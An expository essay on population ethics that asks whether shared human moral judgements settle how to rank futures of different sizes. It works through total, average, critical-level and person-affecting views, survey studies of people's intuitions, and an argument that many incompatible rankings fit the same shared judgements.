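# Whether Human Values Extend to the Far Future in Only One Way, and How a Universe Could Be Divided Among Incompatible Extensions

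## The question and the concepts it needs

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, ever live. Its modern form owes much to the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who looked for a satisfactory way of ranking populations in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and did not find one. Some of its questions come up in ordinary life, such as whether to have another child, or how to share life-saving treatment between young people who may later have children and old people who will not. Decisions about the far future raise these questions on a much larger scale, because a civilisation that spread beyond Earth could determine how many people would ever live in a galaxy and what their lives would be like.

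Suppose settlers reach an empty galaxy and must choose among three plans. Under the plan called Few, one billion people live there over its whole history, all with superb lives. Under Many, a hundred billion people live there, with lives that are worth living, but not by a wide margin. Under Empty, the settlers move on and nobody ever lives there. The choice makes no difference to how well off the settlers or people elsewhere are.

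The choice is artificial, but scholars do study similar ones. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, model a planner who ranks far-future populations of different sizes before any of their members has been conceived. Empty also belongs on the list, since Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats it as an open question whether humanity's continued existence is morally desirable at all.

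The settlers may agree completely about everyday morality. They think theft is wrong and kindness is good, and they would cure any illness they could. From these views they can work out how to treat the inhabitants of the galaxy once there are some. They would prevent theft and build hospitals in either Few or Many. But they can't work out from these views which of the two to bring about, or whether to bring about either.

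The blogger Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) compares moral systems to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. The shared stretch stands for judgments common to all the systems, such as that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. Someone who has only faced cases like these has had no occasion to find out which system he holds. Alexander's example of a case where the systems diverge is the creation of people. While creating and destroying people is hard, a utilitarian can avoid deciding whether more lives are better, but once it becomes easy he has to decide. Alexander doesn't claim the idea is original, and *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason to expect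 such divergence. People with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them and must choose what to use them for.

The analogy with trains shows how wide agreement now could coexist with wide disagreement later, but it doesn't establish whether human values are like that.

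The plurality claim is that many incompatible rankings of possible futures fit everything humans share in their moral judgements. The division claim is that no principled rule divides a universe fairly among the rankings people hold. The two claims are often made together, but either could be true without the other. Dozens of rankings might fit, but if there were also a good rule for sharing galaxies among their supporters, the plurality would do little harm. Or exactly one ranking might fit, but many people might fail to work it out and hold others, with no fair rule for dividing the universe among them.

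### Welfare and the zero point

Welfare here means how well a whole life goes for the person living it. A life can be wretched for that person even if it is useful to others, and a good life can contain bad years.

The scale needs a zero, which marks a life neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) define a neutral life as one that is as good for the person as a life without any experiences. They don't compare it with never having existed. On their account, it makes no sense to say that someone gains by being brought into existence, because otherwise there would be nobody to miss out. In *Population Ethics*, Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) count a life as neutral if it contains nothing good or bad, or if the good and bad in it exactly cancel out.

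Where the zero falls can affect comparisons of total welfare between populations of different sizes, but not between populations of the same size. If each person in Few has a welfare of 100 and each person in Many has a welfare of 2, the totals are 100 billion and 200 billion. Someone who thinks the lives in Many are slightly worse than neutral might set the zero three units higher. Each 2 then becomes −1, and the total for Many falls to −100 billion, below the total for Few. Populations of the same size still compare as before, because everyone's figure drops by three units.

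Ranking futures by welfare alone is a simplification. Fanciullo reports in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists think the reasons to prevent extinction come partly from values attached to the existence of humanity itself, beyond the welfare of future people. In *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) sets out the usual practice of assuming that such other values are equal in the outcomes being compared. Someone who cares about these values will have even more rankings to choose from.

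### Fixed populations, variable populations and extensions

A fixed-population comparison is between two outcomes in which the same people exist. The choice of whether to cure a patient is roughly of this kind. In a variable-population comparison, the outcomes differ in who exists or in how many people exist. The settlers face only variable-population comparisons. These include comparisons between outcomes with equal numbers of different people, which matter for the views about particular persons described below.

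An extension is a ranking of all possible populations that agrees with the shared judgements about familiar cases and also settles the cases they leave open. In population economics, Blackorby and colleagues use the word in a similar way, for rankings that extend principles for fixed populations, and they note that there are many ways to extend them. Greaves likewise says that a theory of fixed-population cases "underdetermines" a theory of variable-population ones. Her example is someone who has decided that, among outcomes with the same people, the one with more total welfare is better. That person still has to decide whether to rank outcomes by total welfare, average welfare or some mixture of the two when the number of people changes.

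Even a complete and exact theory of fixed populations therefore leaves this gap. Ordinary shared judgements are much less exact, so they leave more open to begin with. How much they rule out depends on what people actually agree about, including any agreement about creating people, and that has to be settled by evidence.

### The main views

If n is the number of people who ever live and S is the sum of their welfare, three of the main views can be written as short formulas. The table applies them to the galaxy, using the same invented welfare figures as before and a critical level of 5.

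| View | Value of a population | Few | Many | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | S | 100 billion | 200 billion | 0 |
| Average | S/n | 100 | 2 | undefined |
| Critical-level (c = 5) | S − cn | 95 billion | −300 billion | 0 |

On the total view, the population with the larger sum of welfare is better. Adding a happy person therefore improves a population, just as making an existing person happier does. If the lives in Many had a welfare of only 0.01, the total view would still rank Many above Few once Many had more than ten trillion people. Parfit named the general version the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

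The average view ranks populations by welfare per person. It puts Few far above Many, but it doesn't rank Empty taken alone, because the average welfare of zero people is undefined. A supporter can fix this by stipulation. More strangely, n and S cover everyone who ever lives anywhere, so the right plan for the galaxy depends on the lives of people on other worlds. If a hundred billion people elsewhere have an average welfare of 10, the overall average is about 10.9 with Few, 6 with Many and 10 with Empty, so Many comes last. If those people averaged only 1, the overall averages would be about 2, 1.5 and 1, and filling the galaxy with modest lives would be better than leaving it empty.

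Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, make this point with a case much like that of the settlers. A small group leaves Earth, drifts through space for generations and founds a colony near a distant star. The colonists have lost all contact with Earth, and nothing either group does affects the other. It seems odd that the colonists should need to know how many people live on Earth, or how well, to tell which of their own options is best. They don't need to know this on the total and critical-level views, because the unaffected people add the same amount to the value of every option.

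On a critical-level view, the value of adding a life is its welfare minus a fixed level c. The total view is the special case in which c is zero. Defenders usually want c to be positive, so creating a life with welfare between zero and c makes the outcome worse even though the life is good for the person who lives it. This differs from moving the zero point, which changes which lives count as good for the people who live them. In the galaxy, Few ranks above Many once c exceeds roughly 1.01, and Many ranks below Empty once c exceeds 2.

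Such a view does not recommend killing people whose welfare is under the critical level, although some people fear that it does. Blackorby and colleagues show this with an example in which the critical level, c, is 2. If one person has a lifetime welfare of 4 and another has a lifetime welfare of 1, the outcome has a value of (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If ending the second person's life early would reduce that person's lifetime welfare to 0, the value would fall to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0, because someone who dies still counts among the people who have lived. If the second person does not exist yet, however, the value is 2 without the new life and 1 with it, so it is better not to create that person.

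When the number of people, n, is fixed, S/n and S − cn rise and fall exactly as S does, so all three formulas rank outcomes the same way. Nobody could find out which formula a person accepts by asking only about such cases.

Person-affecting views vary, but they share the idea that what matters is the welfare of people who exist anyway, and that creating a happy person does not in itself make things better. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this in 1973 as being "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Many find this obvious, but it is hard to turn into a ranking of outcomes. Greaves repeats an argument by John Broome that shows why. If "neutral" means that adding a person leaves the outcome exactly as good as before, then adding someone with welfare 5 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person with welfare 100. The two additions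 would then be equally good, which is plainly false.

Defenders have tried several ways around this. Some count only the welfare of people who will exist whatever is decided. Others add up how far each person falls short of the best life they could have had. Still others say that outcomes with different people are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A settler who held this last view would say that none of the three plans for the galaxy is better than another, which does not help the settler choose one.

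Most people with person-affecting sympathies hold that it is bad to create people whose lives are worse than neutral, but not good to create people whose lives are better than neutral. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. The total view has no such asymmetry, since a life at −10 subtracts exactly as much value as a life at +10 adds. Chappell and colleagues illustrate a drawback of the asymmetry with a world in which nearly everyone has an excellent life, but a few people have a rare disease that makes their lives not worth living. On the simplest version of the asymmetry, the good lives count for nothing and the bad ones count against the world, so an empty world is better. A single such patient in Few would therefore make Empty the better plan. On versions that treat happy lives as incomparable with nonexistence, rather than as having zero value, Few is neither better nor worse than Empty.

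### Which outcome is better, and what one ought to do

All of these views are axiologies, rankings of outcomes as better or worse. A complete moral theory must also say what people ought to do, which doesn't follow automatically from the ranking. Someone may think an outcome better but still refuse to lie or kill to bring it about, or deny that anyone has to give up most of their life for it. Greaves applies this distinction to the total view. If adding a happy person makes the world better, there is presumably some moral reason to have a child, but other reasons may easily outweigh it, and there need not be a duty to have children. Likewise, the settlers could accept that Many is the best plan but deny that they are obliged to carry it out.

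Greaves thinks rankings of populations matter even to people who don't believe one must always produce the best outcome, though some readers conclude otherwise. Nearly everyone who believes in rights or personal prerogatives also believes that it matters how well things turn out, and so needs some ranking. A few philosophers, including John Taurek and Philippa Foot, have doubted this.

The plurality claim is about axiology, while the division claim is about how parties with different axiologies ought to treat one another, which none of their rankings settles. A settler guided by the total view alone would give the whole galaxy to Many and count each star system conceded to Few as a loss. Anyone who wants the settlers to share needs a further premise about what settlers owe to people who rank the plans differently.

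## What humans share, and what they think about creating people

A human universal is a trait, practice or judgement found in every known human society. If any shared judgement decides between Few, Many and Empty, a collection of universals is one place to look for it. The best-known collection is in *Human Universals* (Brown, 1991), where the American anthropologist Donald Brown describes an imaginary tribe, the Universal People, who have the traits that all known peoples share.

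### What anthropologists have found in every society

Brown was at first sceptical about human universals. Looking back on his book *Human Universals* (1991), Brown (2017) recalls losing a bet against a colleague who claimed that some sex differences in sexual behaviour are universal. Several famous counterexamples to universals had also just been discredited. In 1983, for instance, Ekkehart Malotki refuted the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim that the Hopi of Arizona had no sense of time.

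According to a note accompanying Brown's list, he compiled it in 1989, mainly from behaviour and speech that ethnographers had recorded. He left out traits that most but not all cultures have, and rules of the form "any culture with trait A has trait B". Brown now says that he would reconsider counting the Oedipus complex as universal, and that scholars have since revised the universals of colour naming he summarised.

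Most of the list has nothing to do with morality. Brown includes antonyms, baby talk and belief in the supernatural. A behavior can also be universal without anyone approving of it. According to a table in University of Wisconsin Extension's *LSC Family and Diversity Issues Supplement* (2015), some members of every population commit homicide, and every culture has rules against it. Only the rules help settlers who want to know what everyone agrees on.

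Brown's list includes several moral traits. The Universal People forbid murder and rape, have a concept of fairness, recognise property, exchange favours, admire generosity and prefer their own children and close kin to strangers.

Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested this more systematically in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting what others already possess. They found 962 such judgements, 961 of which were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance. In a 2024 follow-up, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used a computer to count morally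 relevant words in the records of 256 societies, and again found most of the seven values in most societies.

These counts are good evidence that hardly anyone condemns cooperation as such, but weaker evidence of what people do when two of the values conflict. Two societies may both admire loyalty to kin and fairness, and still disagree about an official who gives a job to his nephew.

All seven kinds of behaviour, and the moral items on Brown's list, concern dealings among people who already exist, not how many people there should be. A favour is owed to the person who did it, and theft requires an owner. The closest items on Brown's list are marriage, the regulation of sex and the customs surrounding childbirth, but a society could have all of these without any view on whether a valley with a thousand contented people is better than one with a hundred. Many peoples prize large families,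 but a man who wants sons to work his land and tend his grave wants them for his own family's sake, and may wish his neighbour had fewer.

No known universal settles how many people there should be, but one may still exist. Brown points out that existing studies of many peoples omit the details needed to identify particular universals, and few ethnographers had any reason to ask how many people a galaxy should contain. Curry and colleagues were looking for cooperation, so their coding would have missed any rule about population size in the records.

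Psychologists can ask people directly, but it matters whom they ask. In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan objected that their colleagues draw conclusions about humanity from participants who mostly come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and who are often unusual by world standards. Brown concedes that the easier methods are imperfect, and treats wide comparison among ethnographic studies, or some proxy for it, as the final test of any universal. This reasonably defends his list, although he grants that such comparison also risks ethnocentric bias. It does little to defend questionnaires about population ethics, because the main ones have only American respondents.

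### Adding a happy person or an unhappy one

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with Americans recruited online and paid about 40 cents each. The abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the figures for the separate studies add up to 4,776 recruits, of whom 4,191 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed checks or rejected the premises.

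One experiment tested the idea that creating a happy person is morally neutral. It used a welfare scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, through 0, a neutral state, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable. The 157 participants imagined a world of one million people, all at 0, and rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding someone at +100 and 3.08 for adding someone at −100, so on average participants considered adding the happy person about as good as adding the suffering person was bad. Adding someone at 0 received an average of 4.23, slightly above "equally good".

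Caviola and colleagues repeated the test with 369 other people, half of whom started from an empty world and half from a world of 10 billion people at happiness level 0. In the empty world, the happy person scored 5.64 and the unhappy one 2.38. In the populated world, the scores were 4.74 and 3.14. The starting population should make no difference on the total view, but it matters a great deal on the average view, because one new person determines the average in an empty world and barely changes it among 10 billion. The results count against neutrality about happy lives but don't clearly support the total view.

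It is also possible, given the mean of 5.06 and the spread that Caviola and colleagues report, that a third of the participants answered "equally good", as a believer in neutrality would. Stijn Bruers, one of two evaluators whose comments appear in Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, had only weak confidence in the finding. He expected answers to depend on which populations people are asked to compare, and thought that people might favour the asymmetry more strongly when it helps them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

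In an earlier set of surveys, reported in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) told American respondents about a happy couple with two children who were undecided about having a third. In the scenario, the couple knew various facts about the child, and respondents judged whether each should count morally for having the child, count against it or make no difference. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that the child would have an especially bad life, not worth living. Spears included others, such as a talent for sports, to make the exercise less strange.

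In two surveys, of 232 and 186 people, about 74 and 75 per cent respectively said that a good life counted in favour of creating a person and a bad life counted against it. Only 12.5 and 15.1 per cent gave answers that fit the asymmetry, the view that a bad life is a reason against creating a person but a good life is irrelevant.

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that these figures don't show what most people think about creating happy lives. A happy child would probably delight its parents and siblings, which is a reason to have the child other than the child's own happiness. The couple may also be hesitating because they fear that the child will be ill, and news of a happy life would remove that fear. Or the child's joys might justify the pains that any life contains without being a reason to create the child. A respondent with any of these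 thoughts had only three answers to choose from, and would probably have ticked "in favour". Some respondents might also have had religious reasons for wanting children.

Spears had tried to deal with the effect on the family by telling respondents in a further survey to assume that everyone except the new child would be equally well off either way. This made no difference to their answers. Aaron replies that the parents in the story might not know that the others would be equally well off, and might worry about neglecting duties to the children they already have even if nobody's welfare would change.

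Aaron also noticed a large gap between the surveys. In Spears's later ones, respondents considered a single quality of life on a scale from 0 to 10, and even for a life at 10, no more than about 47 per cent overall said that it counted in favour of having the child. Respondents in the earlier surveys judged a very good and a very bad life together, which may have prompted some of them to treat the two alike. Because the figure fell from about 74 to 47 per cent, quoting the higher figure alone as the share of Americans who reject the asymmetry would be misleading. In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears also objects that the asymmetry conflicts with several combinations of well-supported principles, which may be right but is not evidence about how many people share his view.

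### Weighing suffering against happiness

Participants seemed to weigh happiness and suffering equally when they added one person at a time, but to give suffering more weight when Caviola and colleagues asked them about whole populations. In one experiment, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants. Some participants were told that part of the population always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. They said how many inhabitants would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants considered a world where everyone had the same mixture of the two feelings over a lifetime, and gave almost the same answer, 75 per cent.

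They may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. To test this, Caviola and colleagues asked a new group of 278 people about milder feelings and told them that the good and bad experiences were equally strong, so that an hour of each would cancel out for the person who had them. The average requirement fell to about 62 per cent, but the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of the participants said that 50 or 51 per cent was enough. Many people therefore weigh the two equally, as the total view does, while others require happiness to outweigh suffering by a wide margin.

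A further experiment varied the intensity of happiness and suffering on the scale from −100 to +100. When the happy people were only mildly happy and the unhappy people suffered extremely, participants required 82 per cent to be happy. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, they still required 62 per cent. If "mild" means one point on the scale and "extreme" a hundred, someone who added up welfare would have required a little over 99 per cent in the first case and about 1 per cent in the second. The participants' answers shifted in the same direction, but by too little to have come from such a sum. They may not have taken the scale literally, or they may have thought that any world where many people suffer, even mildly, should have a happy majority.

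The wording of the question also matters. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people demanded more happiness when asked whether they would push a button to create such a population than when asked only about its value. In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering reports that the average answer to the button question was about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. This figure is second-hand and comes from an advocacy group, but a large difference would not be surprising, because pushing the button would make the participant responsible for the people who suffer.

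### Total or average welfare

The remaining experiments bear directly on the choice between Few and Many. Caviola and colleagues first asked 789 people which of two civilisations they would prefer to come into existence, one ten times the size of the other. All the inhabitants were equally happy or, in another version, equally unhappy, and neither civilisation lacked resources or space. On the average view, the two are equally good. On a scale where 7 is a strong preference for the larger civilisation, the average rating when the inhabitants were happy was 5.12 for 10,000 against 1,000 people, 4.33 for 10 million against 1 million, and 3.71 for 10 billion against 1 billion, so participants slightly preferred the smaller civilisation in the last case. Their median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. When the inhabitants were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation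 at every size, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

Some participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments, even though they had accepted that there would be none. Their reluctance to create billions of people may therefore come partly from a belief about what happens when so many live together, rather than entirely from their values.

The next experiment kept total welfare fixed. Given a choice between 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40, most participants preferred the 4,000. When asked afterwards, fewer than half recognised that the totals were equal. Those who had worked out the totals correctly showed the same pattern, so bad arithmetic does not explain the preference.

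Caviola and colleagues then tested whether participants preferred higher total or higher average happiness. Participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with a larger, somewhat less happy population. The researchers told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think hard. In the table, 1 means a definite preference for the 1,000 people, 4 means the two populations are equally good, and 7 means a definite preference for the larger population.

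| Larger population | Its total welfare, as a multiple of the smaller population's | First reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 500 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 500,000 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants accepted a small drop in individual welfare if it meant many more people, but on average they would not accept a drop by half, even if total welfare became half a million times as large. The halved lives, at +50, would still be far better than lives barely worth living, so most of these participants would probably prefer Few to Many.

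Strangely, their attachment to the average also led them to favour adding miserable lives. In the last experiment, one civilisation had 1,000 people at −100, and the other had 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90. Participants tended to prefer the second, which has a slightly higher average. They also tended to think that a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 became worse when 1,000 people at +10 were added, even though those lives were also worth living.

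Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people?*, found mixed answers on population size. In one survey, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" and "many more" people. Caviola and colleagues report that 46 per cent thought the larger population better when everyone had an excellent life, and 35 per cent when the lives were merely good. When the lives were bad, 69 per cent thought the smaller population better. Spears took the responses to suggest that population size matters to social welfare, since many participants thought that more people with good lives could be an improvement if average well-being fell little or not at all.

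### Disagreement, conflict and unsettled answers

A survey might fail to reveal a shared ranking of populations because people disagree with one another, because a single person's answers conflict, or because people have no settled answer. The quality of the evidence for these explanations varies widely.

People clearly disagree about creating people. When Caviola and colleagues asked about adding people at +10 to a civilisation at +100, or people at −10 to one at −100, 40 per cent of participants gave the most extreme answer favouring the better average and 7 per cent gave the opposite extreme, favouring the better total. Spears's respondents also disagreed on nearly every question except whether a miserable life is a reason against having a child.

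Caviola and colleagues go further and conclude that most individuals hold a mixture of the total and average views, because average answers fell between the two and only a minority of participants (between 33 and 47 per cent, depending on how well off the added people were) chose either end of the scale. This conclusion is less secure, since an average near the middle could come from two groups with opposite views. The ends of the scale also meant "much better", so a firm believer in the average view who thought the difference was modest might well have chosen 2 or 3.

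To show that one person's answers conflict, a researcher needs both answers from the same person. Much of the apparent inconsistency in these experiments is between the answers of different people. For example, some participants required three happy people for each unhappy one, while different participants thought that adding a happy person was as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. In the last experiment, though, the same participants chose between the civilisations and then said in general terms whether it is good or bad for new people to come into existence if they are less happy, or less unhappy, than the current average. In the happy version, 27 per cent favoured the total view on this general question and the average view in the concrete cases, as did 35 per cent in the unhappy version. Unless they understood the general question differently, perhaps as being about what is good for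 the new people themselves, roughly three in ten contradicted themselves within a few minutes.

It is harder to tell whether people have settled answers. Given the option, fewer than 2 per cent of participants said that a question about adding a person made no sense to them or that they didn't know. But people readily answer questions they have never thought about, so this doesn't show that they had a view beforehand. Participants also had no option to say that two populations are incomparable, a view some philosophers hold.

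Small prompts changed the results. When the lives were happy, participants who were told to reflect answered about half a point closer to the total view on a seven-point scale. Spears found something similar with a short test of tricky arithmetic problems, which psychologists use to put people in a deliberate frame of mind. Aaron estimates from Spears's graphs that about 56 per cent of those who took the test first counted the best possible life as a reason to have the child, against about 38 per cent of those who didn't. These experiments compared different groups of people, and none asked the same people again after a month of thought. Many participants probably had no settled view, but the experiments don't establish this.

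If the settlers merely disagree with one another, each may have a complete ranking of the three plans, and they share only the judgements common to all their rankings. If a settler's own answers conflict, no ranking agrees with all of them, so he has to give some up. If a settler has no definite answer, several rankings may fit everything he believes, even before he considers anyone else's views.

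In this work, the judgement about creating people that comes closest to being shared is that it is bad to create miserable ones. In Spears's first two surveys, between 87 and 90 per cent of the respondents whose answers he kept counted a life not worth living as a reason against having the child. Even if people everywhere agreed, that would not decide between the total view, critical-level views and the asymmetry, which are all consistent with this judgement. It also would not help the settlers choose among Few, Many and Empty, since nobody in any of them has a life not worth living.

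## How the same shared judgements extend to many rankings

Suppose people agreed about far more than the surveys suggest, so that whenever two outcomes contained the same number of people, n, everyone ranked them by the sum of welfare, S, and calculated S correctly. They would then agree about whom to treat, feed or educate in any population of a fixed size. Their agreement would still not determine how to rank populations of different sizes, and the proof is short.

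### Why the extension is not unique

Any formula V(n, S) that gives each population a number is a complete and consistent extension of the shared judgements, as long as V rises with S whenever n stays the same. Of two populations with n people each, the one with the larger sum then gets the larger number, so V reproduces every judgement that people share. V is complete because any two numbers can be compared, and consistent because numbers never rank populations in a circle.

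Infinitely many rankings fit the same shared judgements. The critical-level formula, S − cn, where S is total welfare and n is the number of people, fits them whatever c is, and each value of c gives a different ranking. If one person sets c at 1 and another sets it at 3, adding somebody with a welfare of 2 improves the outcome on the first person's ranking and worsens it on the second's. The same conflict arises for any two values of c when the added person's welfare lies between them. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga call the step from fixed populations to variable ones a fundamental challenge, and they list proposals for it from 1983 to the 2020s.

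In an invented example, population A has 10 people at welfare level 10, B has 30 at level 5, and C has 80 at level 2.

| Population | People | Welfare of each | Total view | Average view | Critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 5 | 150 | 5 | 90 |
| C | 80 | 2 | 160 | 2 | 0 |

C ranks highest under the total view, A under the average view, and B under a critical-level view with a critical level of 2. Changing the critical level c is enough to put any of the three first: C if c is below 0.2, B if it is between 0.2 and 2.5, and A if it is higher. More generally, because the three populations differ in size, the requirement on V doesn't restrict the numbers it gives them. For each of the six possible orders, some acceptable V ranks the populations in that order.

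The shared judgements compare only outcomes with the same number of people. To extend them to different numbers, Blackorby and colleagues ask, for each population, how well off an added person would have to be for the outcome to be exactly as good as before, with everyone else unaffected. If every population has such a level of wellbeing, these levels and the same-number judgements together determine the whole ranking.

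If we add twenty people to A, one at a time, each at the welfare level that leaves the outcome exactly as good as before, the enlarged population is as good as A and has 30 people, so we can compare its sum with B's 150. On the total view, the added people have welfare 0, the enlarged sum is 100, and B is better. On the average view, they have welfare 10, the sum is 300, and A is better. With a critical level of 2, they have welfare 2, the sum is 140, and B is slightly better. Supporters of all three views compare the sums in the same way and disagree only about the welfare of the twenty added people.

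In 1986 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed another family of extensions, which Blackorby and colleagues call number-dampened. In these, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a positive function of its size, f(n). If f(n) is n, this is the total view, and if f(n) is a constant, it is the average view. Other functions give something in between. In one of Blackorby and colleagues' examples, f is 1, 2 and 2.6 for populations of one, two and three people, and 3 for all larger ones, so the principle matches the total view for populations of one or two and the average view for populations of four or more. Greaves explains that such compromises appeal because an extra happy life may seem more worth creating if only ten other people will ever live than if 100 billion will.

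Suppose that f(n) is n/(n + k), where k controls how quickly numbers stop mattering. A is the best of the three populations if k is 20, B is best if k is 100, and C is best if k is 1,000. Agreement about every fixed population gives no evidence about k.

Some rankings cannot be written as formulas of this kind. One example ranks populations by average welfare and breaks exact ties in favour of the larger one. It ranks every pair, but no assignment of one real number to each population can represent it. *Population ethics and the existence of value functions* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) corrected an earlier theorem by showing that the usual continuity condition for fixed populations does not guarantee a numerical formula, and that a stronger one is necessary. Other rankings keep all the same-number judgements but leave some comparisons between populations of different sizes undecided.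 *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) describes a class of these. V also ignores who the people are, so someone who cares about that, as supporters of person-affecting views do, can choose from further rankings.

The assumption that everybody ranks fixed populations by S also overstates agreement, since many philosophers give extra weight to the welfare of the worst off. The proof still holds if we replace S with a sum weighted in this way, and disagreement about the weights would only add more extensions.

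The shared judgements do exclude some rankings, such as Geometrism. The philosopher Theodore Sider devised it in 1991 as a counterexample to a claim about population theories, but did not endorse it. Among people with good lives, Geometrism gives the most weight to the best off. Greaves gives the example of Jim, whose welfare is 100, and Bob, whose welfare is 20. Moving 40 units from Jim to Bob would leave both at 60 and the sum unchanged, but Geometrism ranks this outcome as worse. Anyone who ranks fixed populations by S can therefore reject Geometrism without taking a view about population size.

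### Learning morality from ordinary cases

Many extensions could exist even if everyone held the same one. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* suggests how people could come to hold different ones, starting with happiness. Scandinavian countries are the happiest in the world when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries are when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries are when they ask how meaningful people find their lives. Still, everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family and plenty of time for surfing is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

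Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from such clear cases. The cases fit both the idea that happiness is satisfaction with one's life and the idea that it is positive emotion, so they don't determine which idea she acquires. If she later hears of a Finn who is very satisfied with life but feels little positive emotion, and a Costa Rican for whom the reverse is true, she will probably have an opinion about who is happier. Another child may have the opposite opinion because of an accident in how they each learned the word. The two might agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never notice that their concepts differ.

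On Alexander's account, people learn morality in much the same way, from cases on which several moral systems agree. He first compares the result to the statistical relationship between grip strength and arm strength, which are correlated even though the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. He then decides that this comparison is too mild. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, whereas a religious believer would find a universe of nervous tissue in permanent euphoria abominable. So he turns to the comparison with train lines.

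He admits he doesn't know how children learn, so this is a conjecture. The surveys of population ethics loosely fit the conjecture, because some participants strongly favoured the better average and others the better total. But nobody checked whether those participants agreed about fixed populations, and they may have learned different moralities from the start.

Alexander thinks the divergence is a problem only for ethical subjectivists like himself, by which he means people who hold that ethics is about our own conception of morality. If people formed that conception entirely from cases where the rankings agree, there may be no fact about which ranking it follows where they diverge. He finds the conflict within himself as well as between people. His own principle is something like following all the rankings at once, so he is appalled both by a utilitarianism that fills the universe with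 people and by one that would have nobody born. An ethical naturalist, who thinks that moral facts are natural facts and don't depend on our conception of them, can in Alexander's view just do whatever is actually ethical. For the naturalist there is an answer, but finding it is harder than Alexander makes it sound, because much of the available evidence consists of the same ordinary judgements.

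In one of several objections to the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader refuses to answer extreme cases at all. He thinks people have slowly built a morality that works in a particular kind of world, and that they should keep the world within that morality's limits and extend those limits gradually. This is sensible advice for dilemmas people can avoid, but the settlers can't avoid theirs, because moving on without choosing a plan amounts to choosing Empty.

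Another reader proposes keeping all the rankings, rescaling them so that they roughly agree in ordinary cases, and choosing the option whose lowest score on any of them is highest. This is meant to guarantee that nobody is worse off than in the ordinary world by the standard of any ranking in the set. But someone has to decide which cases are ordinary. If we treat populations of 10 as ordinary and rescale the three views in the table to agree exactly about them, A scores 100 on every view, while the lowest scores for B and C are 50 and 20, so the rule picks A. If the ordinary size is 30, the rule picks B, and if it is 80, the rule picks C. The rule favours familiar population sizes, which may be wise on Earth, but no population size is familiar for an empty galaxy.

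A third reader asks why Alexander feels disgust if he has no real moral system underneath, since somebody without one should be indifferent to both extremes. Another commenter, gjm, replies that an instinctive reaction is different from a moral judgement. People may react more strongly to the killing of cute animals than of ugly ones, but decide after reflection that cuteness is irrelevant. The third reader insists that it is his considered judgement that painlessly exterminating all sentient beings is evil, and so is filling the universe with meaningless ones. If so, an extension has to fit these judgements too. They exclude some rankings, but the average view, many critical-level views and many number-dampened ones would remain.

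### Variety, duplicates and other open questions

Judgements about ordinary cases also leave open questions that aren't about population size. No two people have ever lived exactly the same life, so nobody has had to decide how much a second, identical life would be worth. Suppose the value of a population of n people living D different lives is S − k(n − D), where S is their total welfare and k is the penalty for each duplicate. As long as all lives differ, D equals n, so there is no penalty and the formula matches the total view. We could determine k only by judging cases with duplicates. If k is 0, eleven identical people at welfare 10 are better than ten different people at welfare 10, by 110 to 100. If k is 10, they are worse, by 10 to 100.

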